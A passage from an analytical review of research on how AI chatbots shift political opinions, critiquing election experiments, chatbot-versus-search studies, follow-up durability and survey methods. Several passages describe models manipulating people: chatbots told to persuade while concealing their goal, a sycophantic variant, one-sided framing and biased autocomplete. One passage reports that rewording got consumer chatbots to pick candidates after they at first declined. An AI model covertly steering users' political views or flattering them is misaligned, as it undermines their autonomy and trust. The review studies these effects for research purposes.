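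Vargiu and Nai interpret the pattern as a sign of imbalances in what the models "know". If a model has learned from text in which false claims more often favour the right, it may repeat them when it argues for that side. Lin and colleagues also had 12 models not used in the American experiment reply to the opening statements of 400 participants, and the pro-Trump replies again scored lower, by 49 points on average. But nobody varied the training data, so the explanation remains untested. The contrast between the US and Canada also suggests that the candidate may matter more than the side of politics.

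Some of the difference may come from the scoring, although the researchers tested it carefully. Another Perplexity model's ratings of 207 news articles correlated at 0.79 with the average rating from three professional fact-checkers, and a panel balanced between Democrats and Republicans tended to agree with the verdicts on all 80 campaign statements it saw. But sample verdicts in the supplement show that the model scored passages on slant as well as truth. It gave 0 to a passage praising Trump's integrity, partly because the passage was one-sided, and also gave 0 to one praising Harris's integrity. A low score therefore does not always mean a false fact, and some of the 22.5 points may reflect disputed judgments about the candidates.

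### The follow-up survey

Only the American experiment had a follow-up. More than a month later, 84% of participants gave their preferences again. To estimate how much of the change had lasted, Lin and colleagues fitted a regression of the form

change after a month = *a* + *b* × immediate change + *c* × starting preference,

where *b* is the share of the immediate change that remains. They found a value of 0.34 (0.23 to 0.44), or about a third. When they assumed that everyone who failed to return had gone back to their original view, it fell to 0.25.

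The researchers do not discuss how errors in the first answer could bias this method. Suppose a woman's settled view is 70 but she carelessly puts the slider at 64. She answers 70 after the conversation and again a month later. The regression counts this as a lasting 6-point effect of the conversation, although she never changed her mind. Enough slips of this kind would make *b* positive even if the conversations had no effect. The researchers tested their method on simulated data, but the simulation treated every first answer as exact.

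Comparing the two randomly assigned groups a month later avoids the problem. By then, the gap in candidate preference was 26% of the original, or about three-quarters of a point, and was not statistically significant. The share intending to vote for Harris was still 3.0 percentage points higher among those who had talked to the pro-Harris model (0.4 to 5.5), but there was no matching difference in the share intending to vote for Trump. The results are compatible with either a third of the shift in preference lasting or none of it.

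### Choosing a candidate and judging an issue

In the Levers study, persuasive conversations had an average effect of 9.4 percentage points relative to a neutral control group. The nearest equivalent in the election experiments is half the gap between the opposing groups, which is about 5 points in Canada and Poland and 1.4 in the US. Among people without strong views on psychedelics, half the gap is about 11 points, close to the Levers result.

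A preference between candidates depends on many things, including party loyalty, judgments of character and views on dozens of issues. A voter might come to accept the net zero target and still prefer the candidate who opposes it, because she trusts him on taxes. The Levers study also assigned issues at random from a large bank, so people often discussed something they had seldom thought about. Participants in the election experiments discussed what mattered most to them, and their opinions on those topics were presumably more settled.

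The comparison is still rough, because the election conversations had three rounds, against an average of seven turns in the Levers study, and used different models, instructions and scales. Vargiu and Nai objected in their review that a score of 50 on the election scale could mean liking both candidates, disliking both or not caring. A proper test would randomly assign the same people to discuss either a policy or a candidate, with the same model and a neutral control for each.

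### From stated intentions to voting records

An answer about voting "today" is even weaker evidence of actual voting than a signature or a donation, because it takes no money or effort. The median American participant put their chance of voting at 100%, but about a third of eligible Americans did not vote in 2024. These participants may have been unusually committed, but some people also tell surveys they intend to vote and then do not.

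American states record whether each registered person voted, so researchers could test whether chatbots affect turnout by matching consenting participants to these records and comparing randomly assigned groups. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a field experiment on how text messages from friends affected turnout in the 2018 US midterm elections. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference in turnout, a similar study of chatbots would need roughly 9,000 people in each group, about eight times as many as that experiment had.

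Turnout files do not show whom anyone voted for. Researchers could measure vote choice without relying on self-reports by offering a chatbot in randomly chosen voting districts and comparing the official results with those of the other districts. The study would need many districts, because only some residents would accept the offer and any effect on the rest would be small. But it would measure actual votes, and the result would reflect both how persuasive the chatbot was and how many voters were willing to talk to it.

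## Everyday political questions to chatbots

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the topic and usually told the model which side to take. Outside experiments, people often start the conversation to look something up, and nobody has told the model to persuade them. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues studied this ordinary use for AISI in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026). They asked how common it is in Britain and whether it leaves people better or worse informed than a web search does.

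### How many people ask

AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports a survey of 2,499 UK adults in the four days after the general election of 4 July 2024. Among those who used chatbots, 32% had asked one about politics or current affairs, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. The paper describes these voters as turning to chatbots for information directly relevant to their electoral choice as the country went to the polls.

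The survey question was broader than that. It covered any British political issue or news story in the previous four weeks, so someone who had asked a chatbot about a court case could have answered yes. When asked which sources they had used to follow politics and current affairs, only 9% of respondents named chatbots, while 54% named television. The researchers also recruited the sample online, where regular chatbot users are probably easier to find. The 13% is therefore best read as an upper estimate for 2024.

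It is probably also out of date. The share of US adults who use chatbots rose from a third in 2024 to about half in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). But in a survey of 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October, shortly before the midterm elections, only 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the elections, according to Pew's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). The share was 11% among people under 50 and 4% among older people.

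| What these users wanted to find | Share of the 8% |
|---|---|
| Where candidates stand on the issues | 76% |
| Whether something they had heard or read was accurate | 71% |
| Candidates' lives and careers | 65% |
| Suggestions for how to vote | 40% |
| How to register, or where and how to vote | 40% |

About 3% of American adults were asking a chatbot for suggestions on how to vote. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes one of the heavier users, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot said it shouldn't tell him how to vote, but offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose.

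Estimates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 American adults, about 56% said they never use chatbots to learn about politics, so up to 44% do at least occasionally. Many people also read AI answers without opening a chatbot. MundoNow's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026) cites a finding by the research organization Institute for Strategic Dialogue that 60% of Americans read the AI-generated summaries in search results.

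Much political use of chatbots has little to do with elections. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analysed real conversations and found that looking up information, writing and working through documents made up 89.5% of what users asked for on political subjects. Those subjects included dealing with public services, as well as parties and ideology.

### A chatbot against a search engine

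To measure what people learn, Luettgau and colleagues recruited 1,147 UK residents from Prolific. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 on a seven-point scale. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral). Participants used it to research two of the four topics, chosen at random, and rated the statements again.

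The two topics that a participant did not research served as her own control. The researchers were in effect calculating

learning = (rise in belief in true statements + fall in belief in false ones) on researched topics − the same sum on the other topics.

Suppose that on the topics a person researched, belief in true statements rises by 0.4 points and belief in false ones falls by 0.3, while on the other topics the rise and fall are 0.1 each. The person's gain in knowledge from the research is then 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 points.

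The researchers estimated learning with a regression designed for ratings in ordered categories, so their results are not in scale points. Learning averaged 0.26 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.32). The estimate was 0.02 higher for chatbots than for search engines (−0.09 to 0.13), and the pattern was similar for all three chatbots. People with a chatbot finished in about 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for those with a search engine.

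Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports much the same result from two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no outside help, and their results were mostly similar to those of Google users. *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, a preprint, reports a less favourable result from a test of the researchers' own chatbot for political searches.

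AISI's experiment is good evidence that chatbots did not leave people much worse informed than a search engine would have. The claim that both worked equally well is harder to support. The researchers decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as practically zero. To show equivalence, the whole interval around the difference had to fall inside that range, but it extends beyond both ends. The researchers claim support because the interval contains the range, which reverses the test, since a tiny study with a very wide interval would also pass. The true difference could be as large as a third of the average learning effect in favour of search, or half of it in favour of chatbots.

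Some of the statements were also poor tests of knowledge. The researchers counted it as true that renewables provide half of the UK's energy and that England and Wales have the highest imprisonment rate in Europe. Renewables provide about half of the UK's electricity but a much smaller share of its energy, and several eastern European countries imprison a larger share of their people. A participant who learned either of these facts would have seemed less well informed. These errors affect both groups, so they do not obviously favour either, but they make a real difference between the groups harder to detect.

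Despite this result, chatbots may still make frequent mistakes. According to MundoNow, the Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, tested chatbots on election questions in 2026 and found at least one factual error in 32.5% of the answers. Users may not notice such errors. In AISI's survey, 87% of those who had asked chatbots about politics thought the answers were accurate, but participants in the expert study barely noticed false claims.

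### Why the persuasive prompt seemed to do nothing

In a further experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues compared the ordinary GPT-4o with two altered versions. They told one to be sycophantic by treating users as experts and telling them what they wanted to hear. They told the other to persuade users of a randomly chosen side of the issue, using only accurate information. Neither instruction had a detectable effect on learning (combined estimate 0.03, interval −0.06 to 0.12). The researchers conclude that the altered versions did not change participants' views more than the ordinary chatbot did.

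This study mainly measured knowledge, while the Levers study measured opinions and found that GPT-4o moved them by more than 8 percentage points. Both results can be true, because a model that argues with true facts can change someone's mind about immigration without leaving her less informed.

The researchers also measured political opinions, but their analysis had little chance of detecting persuasion. It tested whether people became more progressive or more conservative overall, and the regression they describe has no term for the side the model was arguing for. If the model moved half of its users 8 points towards stricter immigration rules and the other half 8 points towards looser ones, the average shift would be zero even though everyone's views had changed. The analysis would also struggle to detect sycophancy, because a chatbot that strengthens everyone's existing views moves progressives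 and conservatives in opposite directions.

Opinions did shift in the comparison with search engines, where the chatbots had no special instructions. Researching a topic made people agree more with progressive positions on it and less with conservative ones, by 0.23 (0.13 to 0.33), which is nearly as large as the learning effect on the same kind of scale. The shift was about the same for chatbots and search engines, with a difference of 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16). Looking something up can therefore change people's political opinions even when nobody is trying to persuade them. The experiment does not show whether the facts themselves favoured the progressive side or whether chatbots and search engines both tended to offer facts that did.

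### Influence without an instruction to persuade

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the framing of an accurate text can by itself change readers' opinions. In the experiment, 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. They read either Wikipedia's summaries or one of three versions written by GPT-4o, all factually accurate, and then gave their opinions on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate.

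| Summary | Average opinion (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 |

The default summaries made readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia's did. On a scale from 0 to 100, the difference would be 2.5 points, about a quarter of the average effect of persuasive conversations in the Levers study. Shu and colleagues describe it as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, but only because the two scores, 3.47 and 3.57, fall on either side of 3.5.

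The evidence for this effect is also limited. The effect was statistically significant across all readers, but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. Both events were protests by groups that the left tends to support, although further checks found that GPT-4o also framed its accounts of anti-union protests and race riots in a liberal way. The comparison is with Wikipedia, which may have its own slant. The evidence for deliberate framing is stronger, because the liberal version shifted opinions in all three groups.

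Conversations can have a similar effect. In the voice experiment reported in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), researchers had some models argue that things had gone "too far" and others that they had "not gone far enough". A third group of participants talked to a model with no position to defend, and their opinions still moved by 0.37 on the study's scale relative to a control group (standard error 0.14). Participants who talked to a "not far enough" model moved by 0.96 in the same direction, while those who talked to a "too far" model moved by 0.38 in the opposite direction. A slant in the model with no assigned position could explain the third group's shift, but people may also change their minds simply because they have talked an issue through.

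AI suggestions can influence people even when they have asked only for help with writing. Mor Naaman of Cornell University and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 2,582 participants, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to the abstract, as given in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, participants wrote about social issues while an AI suggested how to complete their sentences. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* reports that the researchers biased the suggestions to the left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and to the right on fracking and voting rights for convicts.

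Participants' attitudes moved towards the AI's position on a range of topics. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale, or 12.5 points out of 100. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, opinions shifted even among people who ignored the autocomplete suggestions, so the effect cannot come only from people believing what they had let the AI write. The suggestions also shifted opinions more than similar text that participants only read. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither reduced the effect.

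Because the researchers chose the slant, this experiment shows what a biased assistant could do, not what ordinary assistants are doing.

### Accurate answers and one-sided ones

These results are compatible with AISI's finding that chatbots improve knowledge, because a chatbot can influence someone's opinion by which true facts it includes. Suppose someone asks whether Britain should keep its net zero target. A chatbot might give her three true facts about flood damage and one about heating bills, or one about floods and three about bills. Either answer would raise her score on a knowledge test, but the two might well lead her to different opinions. AISI's comparison of chatbots with search engines would also miss any slant they share.

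Chatbots differ in which arguments they present. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports on a Washington Post test of six models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7% and presented both sides in the rest.

A test by Convovo, a research and design studio, suggests that a model can start selecting information before it writes its answer. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that the researchers asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American races. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%. When the models searched the web for candidates' positions, the OpenAI model looked more often for healthcare and abortion, and Grok for immigration,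 taxes, crime and energy. These are all reasonable topics to ask about, and every fact the searches found could be true.

The researchers accessed the models through the developer interface and told them not to hedge. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok at first declined to choose, though simple rewording got them to do so. Few voters would press a chatbot so hard, but the same choice of topics could affect the answer to a milder question.

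It is less clear how much such differences between models affect users. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared how six models affected the beliefs of 4,088 Americans on 12 topics, and found no significant overall differences between the models on any topic. The changes in belief correlated with those in deliberative polls, in which members of the public receive balanced briefings and discuss an issue at length. If this holds for everyday questions, a chatbot may shift opinions in much the same direction as careful public discussion would, and its score on a test of political slant may not predict its influence well.

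## How long the effects last

Nearly all the effects described so far come from answers people gave within minutes of a conversation. Few researchers in this field contact their participants again, according to *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, but AISI and its partners did so for two of their projects. They asked participants in Study 1 of the Levers study for their opinions again after one month, and participants in the expert study after roughly five to ten months.

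### Calculating durability

Durability is the share of the immediate effect that remains at a later survey:

durability = persuasive effect at follow-up / immediate persuasive effect.

Both effects are differences from a control group, so they can shrink over time even if the people who were persuaded keep their new opinions. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) gives an example from a reanalysis of Corbett and Tangen's experiment on correcting misconceptions. Some participants talked to an AI that corrected a false belief, and others to an AI that did not mention it. Over the following two months, the false belief regained 6.0 points in the first group and fell by 9.8 points in the second, although nobody had corrected it there. The gap between the groups therefore shrank by almost 16 points, mostly because of the change in the control group.

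Not everyone answers a second survey, so researchers have to re-estimate the immediate effect among those who do. In a hypothetical example, a conversation moves 1,000 people by an average of 10 points. The average is 14 points among the 600 who later answer the follow-up survey and 4 points among the 400 who don't. At the follow-up, the effect among the 600 is 7 points, so 50% of their initial effect has lasted. Dividing 7 by the 10-point average for all 1,000 people would wrongly give 70%.

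This correction makes the two effects comparable, but it cannot show whether people who did not return kept more or less of their new opinions than those who did. Return rates can also differ between groups. In Corbett and Tangen's experiment, 88% of the people the AI had corrected returned after two months, compared with 80% of those who had talked to the neutral AI.

### One month after the Levers study

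Hackenburg and colleagues report the Study 1 follow-up only for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They analysed participants' first and second conversations separately. The table gives the effects of each conversation and of the 200-word written message, in percentage points, among people who answered both surveys.

| GPT-4o in Study 1 | Immediate effect | Effect after one month | Share remaining |
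|---|---|---|---|
| First conversation | 8.80 | 3.17 (2.14 to 4.19) | 36% |
| Second conversation | 8.99 | 3.75 (2.88 to 4.62) | 42% |
| Written message | 6.05 | 3.00 (1.51 to 4.50) | 50% |

The sample sizes in the supplement imply that about two-thirds of participants returned. The immediate effect of the first conversation was 8.80 pp among those who returned and 8.43 pp in the full sample, so re-estimating it for returners alone makes little difference. The missing third matters more, because if all of them had gone back to their original opinions, the lasting effect across all participants would be about 2.1 pp, a quarter of the immediate effect. The supplement lists no test of whether return rates differed between groups.

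The difference between 36% and 42% is well within the margin of error. Even if we treat the immediate effects as exact, the intervals in the table put the remaining share between 24% and 48% for the first conversation and between 32% and 51% for the second. The written message kept the largest share of its effect but ended up no more persuasive than the first conversation, so somebody choosing between two methods would need to compare the number of points left rather than the share.

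The researchers did not report follow-ups for the other models or for Studies 2 and 3. We therefore don't know whether the effects of larger models, the reward model or the more persuasive GPT-4o of March 2025 last equally well. The extra persuasion from these methods may fade faster than the rest of the effect, as the advantage of conversation over a written message did.

### Five to ten months after the expert study

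In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues sent a new survey invitation to everyone in the expert study who had talked to an AI or human persuader, and to the controls. Of the 4,055 participants in Studies 1 to 3 of the expert study, 2,782 (69%) returned. They rated each issue they had discussed on the same three scales as before. A median of ten months had passed since the conversation in Studies 1 and 2, and five months in Study 3.

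| Persuader | Immediate effect, same conversations | Effect at follow-up | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |
| AI's lead over humans | 5.6 pp | 1.5 pp (0.5 to 2.4) | 27% |

The AI's remaining effect of 1.9 pp is 14.7% of its immediate effect of 12.9 pp. The researchers report 14%, presumably because they used unrounded effects. The interval around the 1.9 pp is much wider than this difference, corresponding to 3% to 26% of the immediate effect. The AI's influence was therefore small but still detectable. The human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable, though an effect of nearly 2 pp could have been missed.

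The researchers conclude that the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, but the data don't show that it kept a larger share. If both had kept 14%, the AI's lead would have shrunk from 5.6 to 0.8 pp, which is within the interval for the measured lead. The researchers had some reason from psychology to expect the AI's effects to fade faster, because opinions that people form without much scrutiny tend to fade sooner, and an AI that sends 300 words in an instant leaves little time to think of objections. The follow-up showed no sign of this, but the estimate for humans is too imprecise to rule it out.

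The AI's lead over humans is the best supported of the three follow-up results. As with the donations, this comparison does not use the control group, so its interval is narrower. Return rates did not differ between people who had talked to an AI and those who had talked to a human. The lead also remained when the researchers reweighted the sample to account for participants who did not return, and when they tested unfavourable assumptions about them.

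The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but they ran the preregistered regressions on the new answers, which left them less room to pick a favourable analysis. Still, the effect's interval begins at 0.4 pp, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

In Study 4 of the expert study, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the conversation about Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave this time. The AI had originally raised 14.7p more per person than the canvassers. At the follow-up, the difference was 1.4p (−2.2p to 5.0p), so at most about a third of the AI's lead remained.

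This matters less for a donation than for an opinion, because the charity had already received the first gift. An opinion that someone is meant to act on later, such as at an election, helps a campaign only if it lasts until then. People who gave the first time may also have felt they had done their share.

### Why the results do not form one curve

It is tempting to combine the two studies and say that about 40% of the effect is left after one month and 14% after ten. If persuasion faded at a constant monthly rate, the share left after *t* months would be

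share after *t* months = (share after one month)^*t*.

No constant rate of fading fits both the 40% of the effect left after one month in the Levers study and the 14% left after ten months. At a constant rate, 40% after one month would mean only 0.01% after ten, and 14% after ten months would mean about 82% after one, twice what the Levers study found. One plausible explanation is that most of an effect fades quickly and a small remainder lasts, since some people may forget an argument within days while others adopt it as their own.

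But the effects in the two studies may have faded at different rates from the start. The Levers follow-up covered one 2024 model under all eight rhetorical strategies, while the expert study used several models with only the information prompt. The issues and control groups also differed. Some participants in the expert study discussed the same issue in more than one of its experiments, so their later answers may reflect two conversations.

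Neither study measured the effect of the same conversation at two later dates, so neither can show on its own how the effect declines over time. The 14% is also an average across people followed up after about five months and people followed up after about ten. To track the decline, researchers would have to randomly assign people from one experiment to follow-ups at different intervals, such as a week, a month, three months and a year.

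### Slower and faster fading elsewhere

The best-known evidence of lasting influence comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in *Science* in 2024. GPT-4 argued against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed, and the reduction in belief had not noticeably faded when the researchers contacted people again after about ten days and after two months. In the Levers study, by contrast, more than half of the effect had disappeared after one month.

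The difference may be due to the subject. Belief in a conspiracy theory often rests on a few specific claims, and people may rarely hear those claims again after seeing a good explanation for them. Opinions on immigration or pensions depend on values as well as facts, and people keep hearing arguments for both sides from politicians and the news. No single experiment has tested this explanation by following up both kinds of conversation.

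The effects of conversations meant to reduce hostility between political parties seem to fade faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), researchers had American Democrats talk for five minutes with a chatbot that explained how Republicans think. A week later, only a small effect of 0.12 standard deviations (0.02 to 0.23) on their feelings towards Republicans remained. The researchers note that the effects of other brief treatments of this kind had largely faded within two weeks to three months. Most effects of the AI conversations in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) did not last either. In the American election experiment, at most about a third of the shift in candidate preference remained after more than a month.

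One small study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), found no fading. It compared a chatbot that argued about moral judgments with a neutral one. The difference between them on the study's index of persuasion was 0.11 immediately afterwards and 0.13 two weeks later. But only about 45 people took part in the follow-up, and the later difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043).

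Hackenburg and colleagues cite field experiments in which human canvassers also achieved lasting changes, reducing prejudice through long conversations, some of them at people's doors. The human results in the expert study come from typed conversations, so they are a poor guide to how long the effects of a good doorstep conversation last.

### Did people only answer to please the researchers?

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as participants giving the ratings they think the researchers want. A participant might raise a rating out of politeness just after hearing ten minutes of arguments for a policy, but would have little reason to repeat it ten months later, when they may not even remember which side their partner took.

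This is a good argument that some of the persuasion was real, but it applies only to the part that lasted. The immediate effect could be a mixture:

immediate effect = real change of opinion + polite answers.

The AI's remaining effect of 1.9 pp at the follow-up could be about 15% of a real 12.9 pp change, or half of a real 3.8 pp change if the rest of the initial effect was politeness. The Levers study gives a stronger lower limit because more of its effect remained. At least 3 to 4 pp of GPT-4o's effect remained a month after the conversation, unless people remembered their earlier answers and repeated them to be consistent.

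The debrief in the Levers study may have made the effects fade sooner, by leading some participants to reconsider their answers once they knew that an AI had been trying to persuade them. A campaign probably wouldn't tell people this, so its effects could last longer than those in the experiment.

### What happens when people keep talking

Since a single conversation leaves so little behind after several months, its influence in practice may depend on how often people have another. Suppose that each conversation moves someone by 9 points, that 40% of the effect is left a month later, and that she talks to the same persuasive chatbot every month. After the second conversation she would be 9 + 3.6 = 12.6 points above where she would otherwise have been, and after the third about 14. The total would level off at

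9 / (1 − 0.4) = 15 points,

and would drop back to 6 points before each new conversation.

This calculation assumes that every conversation works as well as the first. That may overstate the chatbot's effect, because the information prompt calls for facts that are new to the participant, and the chatbot will have fewer of these when it returns to the same issue. People may also learn to discount a persuader they meet repeatedly, as they perhaps did in the quiz experiment with Claude. But reminding people of an argument could make its effect fade less each time. And a voter who talks to chatbots from both sides might end up with roughly the same views she started with.

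The expert study was not designed to test any of this, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave repeated conversations to future research. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides some relevant data, with more than 30,000 turns from persuasive conversations that people had with AI over several sessions. A direct test would randomly assign people to one, three or ten conversations on the same issue and survey them all months after the last one.

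## What the survey method can and cannot show

Nearly all of these experiments rely on paid volunteers who rate an opinion before and after a conversation. Neither random assignment nor a larger sample can correct a flaw that affects every group.

### Demand effects

A participant who guesses what a study is about may give the answer she thinks the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. AISI's design makes guessing easy, because participants answer the same three questions shortly before and after someone argues for one side. Many participants in Studies 2 and 3 of the Levers study did not have to guess what it was about, because they had read the debrief at the end of an earlier study.

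Politeness cannot explain all of GPT-4o's effect, because at least 3 to 4 pp of it remained a month later. Two other results also count against this explanation. People who talked to the smallest model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, had the same reasons to be polite as everyone else, yet they moved by only 1.24 pp. The model may have argued so badly, though, that some of them couldn't tell which answer would please. In Studies 2 and 3, most participants had probably already learned the purpose of the research, yet the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was no more persuasive than in Study 1.

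*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) comes closer to directly testing whether participants were mainly giving the answer they thought was wanted. Researchers varied how much they told people before a conversation with a persuasive chatbot. One group saw a card with the label "AI-generated", and a banner stayed on the screen during the chat. Another group saw the same card with the chatbot's instructions quoted on it, including the side it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal. Disclosing the intent reduced persuasion. If participants had mainly wanted to give the desired answer, telling them what it was should have increased it.

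Some participants may have reacted against being told that the chatbot aimed to persuade them, though. People often resist when they feel that someone is trying to limit their freedom to hold an opinion, a response known as reactance. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found signs of reactance when they described possible campaign contacts to 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK. In both countries, people judged openly persuasive contact less acceptable than informational contact, and a greater threat to their autonomy. The disclosure experiment is therefore evidence against politeness as the main cause of the effects, but it cannot show how many points politeness adds. It also suggests that AISI's results, which come from models told to hide their aim, overstate the effect of a chatbot that declares it.

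Whether participants know they are talking to a machine seems to matter less. Participants in the Levers study knew they might be talking to an AI, while Hackenburg and colleagues withheld this in the expert study. The researchers also did not ask participants in the expert study to guess whether they were talking to an AI, because most would return for more conversations and the question might have influenced those. AI moved opinions considerably in both studies.

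Withholding the partner's identity also helps keep politeness from biasing the comparison between AI and humans. If politeness adds 3 points to the measured effect of both the AI and the human debaters, those points cancel out when the researchers subtract one effect from the other. The same applies to comparisons between two models or two prompts. Politeness biases these comparisons only if people are more polite to some persuaders than to others. This is possible, since participants enjoyed talking to the AI more when it could write at full speed, but the difference would have to be large to account for the AI's lead.

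*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment from outside AI research, used stronger checks for participants giving the answers they thought researchers wanted. In that study, 73% of participants correctly named creators' influence on political attitudes as one purpose of the research, so the researchers compared survey answers with YouTube watch histories, donation choices and official turnout records. The effects were nearly identical whether or not participants had reported accurately about themselves. Opinions also moved to the left among people assigned to creators whose content they did not see as political, and who thus had little idea which answer to give. AISI's petitions and donations are similar checks on behaviour. AISI could also easily ask participants at the end what they thought the researchers hoped to find.

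### Paid volunteers

Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the Levers participants were a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit, and do not represent the British population. Their main results barely changed when they weighted the sample to match the census, counting people from overrepresented groups less and people from underrepresented groups more. If graduates made up 40% of a sample but 30% of the public, for example, each graduate would count as three-quarters of a person. But the census does not record curiosity about AI or patience with long messages, so weighting cannot correct for differences in either.

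The researchers also cite earlier work that found strong correlations between experimental results from online workers and those from nationally representative samples. A strong correlation means the treatments that work best in one sample tend to work best in the other, but it would be just as strong if every effect were half as large among the general public. The researchers accept this and expect the relative effects of prompts, training and personalization to carry over better than the absolute effects.

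In the expert study, the AI was significantly ahead of the human persuaders in nearly all of the 49 subgroups, by between 3.3 and 9.0 pp, and it was ahead in people's first session as well as later ones. This makes it unlikely that the result came from one unusual type of participant or from the people most eager to return. However, everyone in these subgroups had joined Prolific and agreed to take part. A participant who knows little about an issue may still be more willing to read about it than an equally uninformed person who would never sign up.

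Both studies also screened out people who wrote carelessly or seemed disengaged. This improves the data, but it removes the people most likely to skim a chatbot's messages. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the review file for the *Nature* paper, a referee made a related objection to the election experiments. The referee wrote that people who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments, while real voters may be distracted, cynical or reluctant.

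Vargiu and Nai, two of the other referees, suggested that participants' existing chatbot habits could be an important confounder, or hidden cause of the results. Random assignment rules this out as an explanation for the difference between groups, because regular users should be equally common in each. Habits could still affect the size of the difference. If regular users trust chatbots more, a sample with more of them than the electorate will show larger effects than the electorate would. The samples are therefore adequate for comparing methods of persuasion, but they are a weak basis for predicting how many points the average voter would move.

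### Issues with room to move

The ten issues in the first round of Study 1 had moderate public support. This let Hackenburg and colleagues measure shifts in opinion that would otherwise have been cut off at the ends of the scale, but it also favoured larger effects, because opinions that are neither extreme nor settled are easier to change.

Familiarity matters for a different reason. In the Levers study, the researchers cite evidence that people update their views roughly as they would if they were weighing up information, so that those who know less move further. A simple version of this idea treats an opinion as the average of the arguments a person has heard:

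new opinion = (*n* × old average + *k* × new average) / (*n* + *k*),

where *n* is the number of old arguments and *k* the number of new ones. Suppose two people both stand at 40, one after hearing five arguments and the other after hearing 45. A chatbot then gives each of them five new arguments that score 80. The first person rises to 60, but the second only to 44. On issues that rarely make the news, most people resemble the first.

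How the researchers chose issues for the larger bank could have increased this effect. They had GPT-4o cut YouGov's list of 611 topics to 384 by removing those that named individuals, would make little sense outside the UK or were irrelevant to current British politics. The bank therefore leaves out party leaders and some of the most distinctively British disputes, and many people presumably have firm views on these.

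The choice of issues seems to have made little difference. The ten issues in the first round covered familiar subjects such as immigration, taxation and healthcare, and GPT-4o was about as persuasive on them as on the larger set in Studies 2 and 3. Two differences may have cancelled out, since opinions on the ten issues had more room to shift but the issues were also better known. Even so, there is no sign that choosing issues with moderate support inflated the average effects.

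In the expert study, the elite debaters chose the issues, which should have raised the effects of all the persuaders and, if it favoured anyone, favoured the debaters. But every persuader argued for the same side of each issue, so the results show how well an AI can argue for raising the state pension age, for instance, but not against it.

The objection has more force when people apply the results to elections, because the Levers study's bank contains no contest between party leaders.

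### Only one side speaks

In the experiments, each participant faces one persuader and no opponent replies, whereas people in a campaign hear from several sides and can ignore all of them. Vargiu and Nai, writing about both the *Science* and *Nature* papers, call the evidence compelling but say it is unclear how the effects would play out where contrasting messages compete for attention. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary published with the Levers study in *Science*, the political scientist Lisa Argyle (2025) stresses that democratic persuasion works well only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. Argyle had also led one of the smaller experiments that found no clear advantage for conversation over a written message, a result the Levers study contradicts.

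Participants can argue back, but those who began as opponents did so against a persuader with far more facts available. This is a weaker test than a debate between two well-prepared sides.

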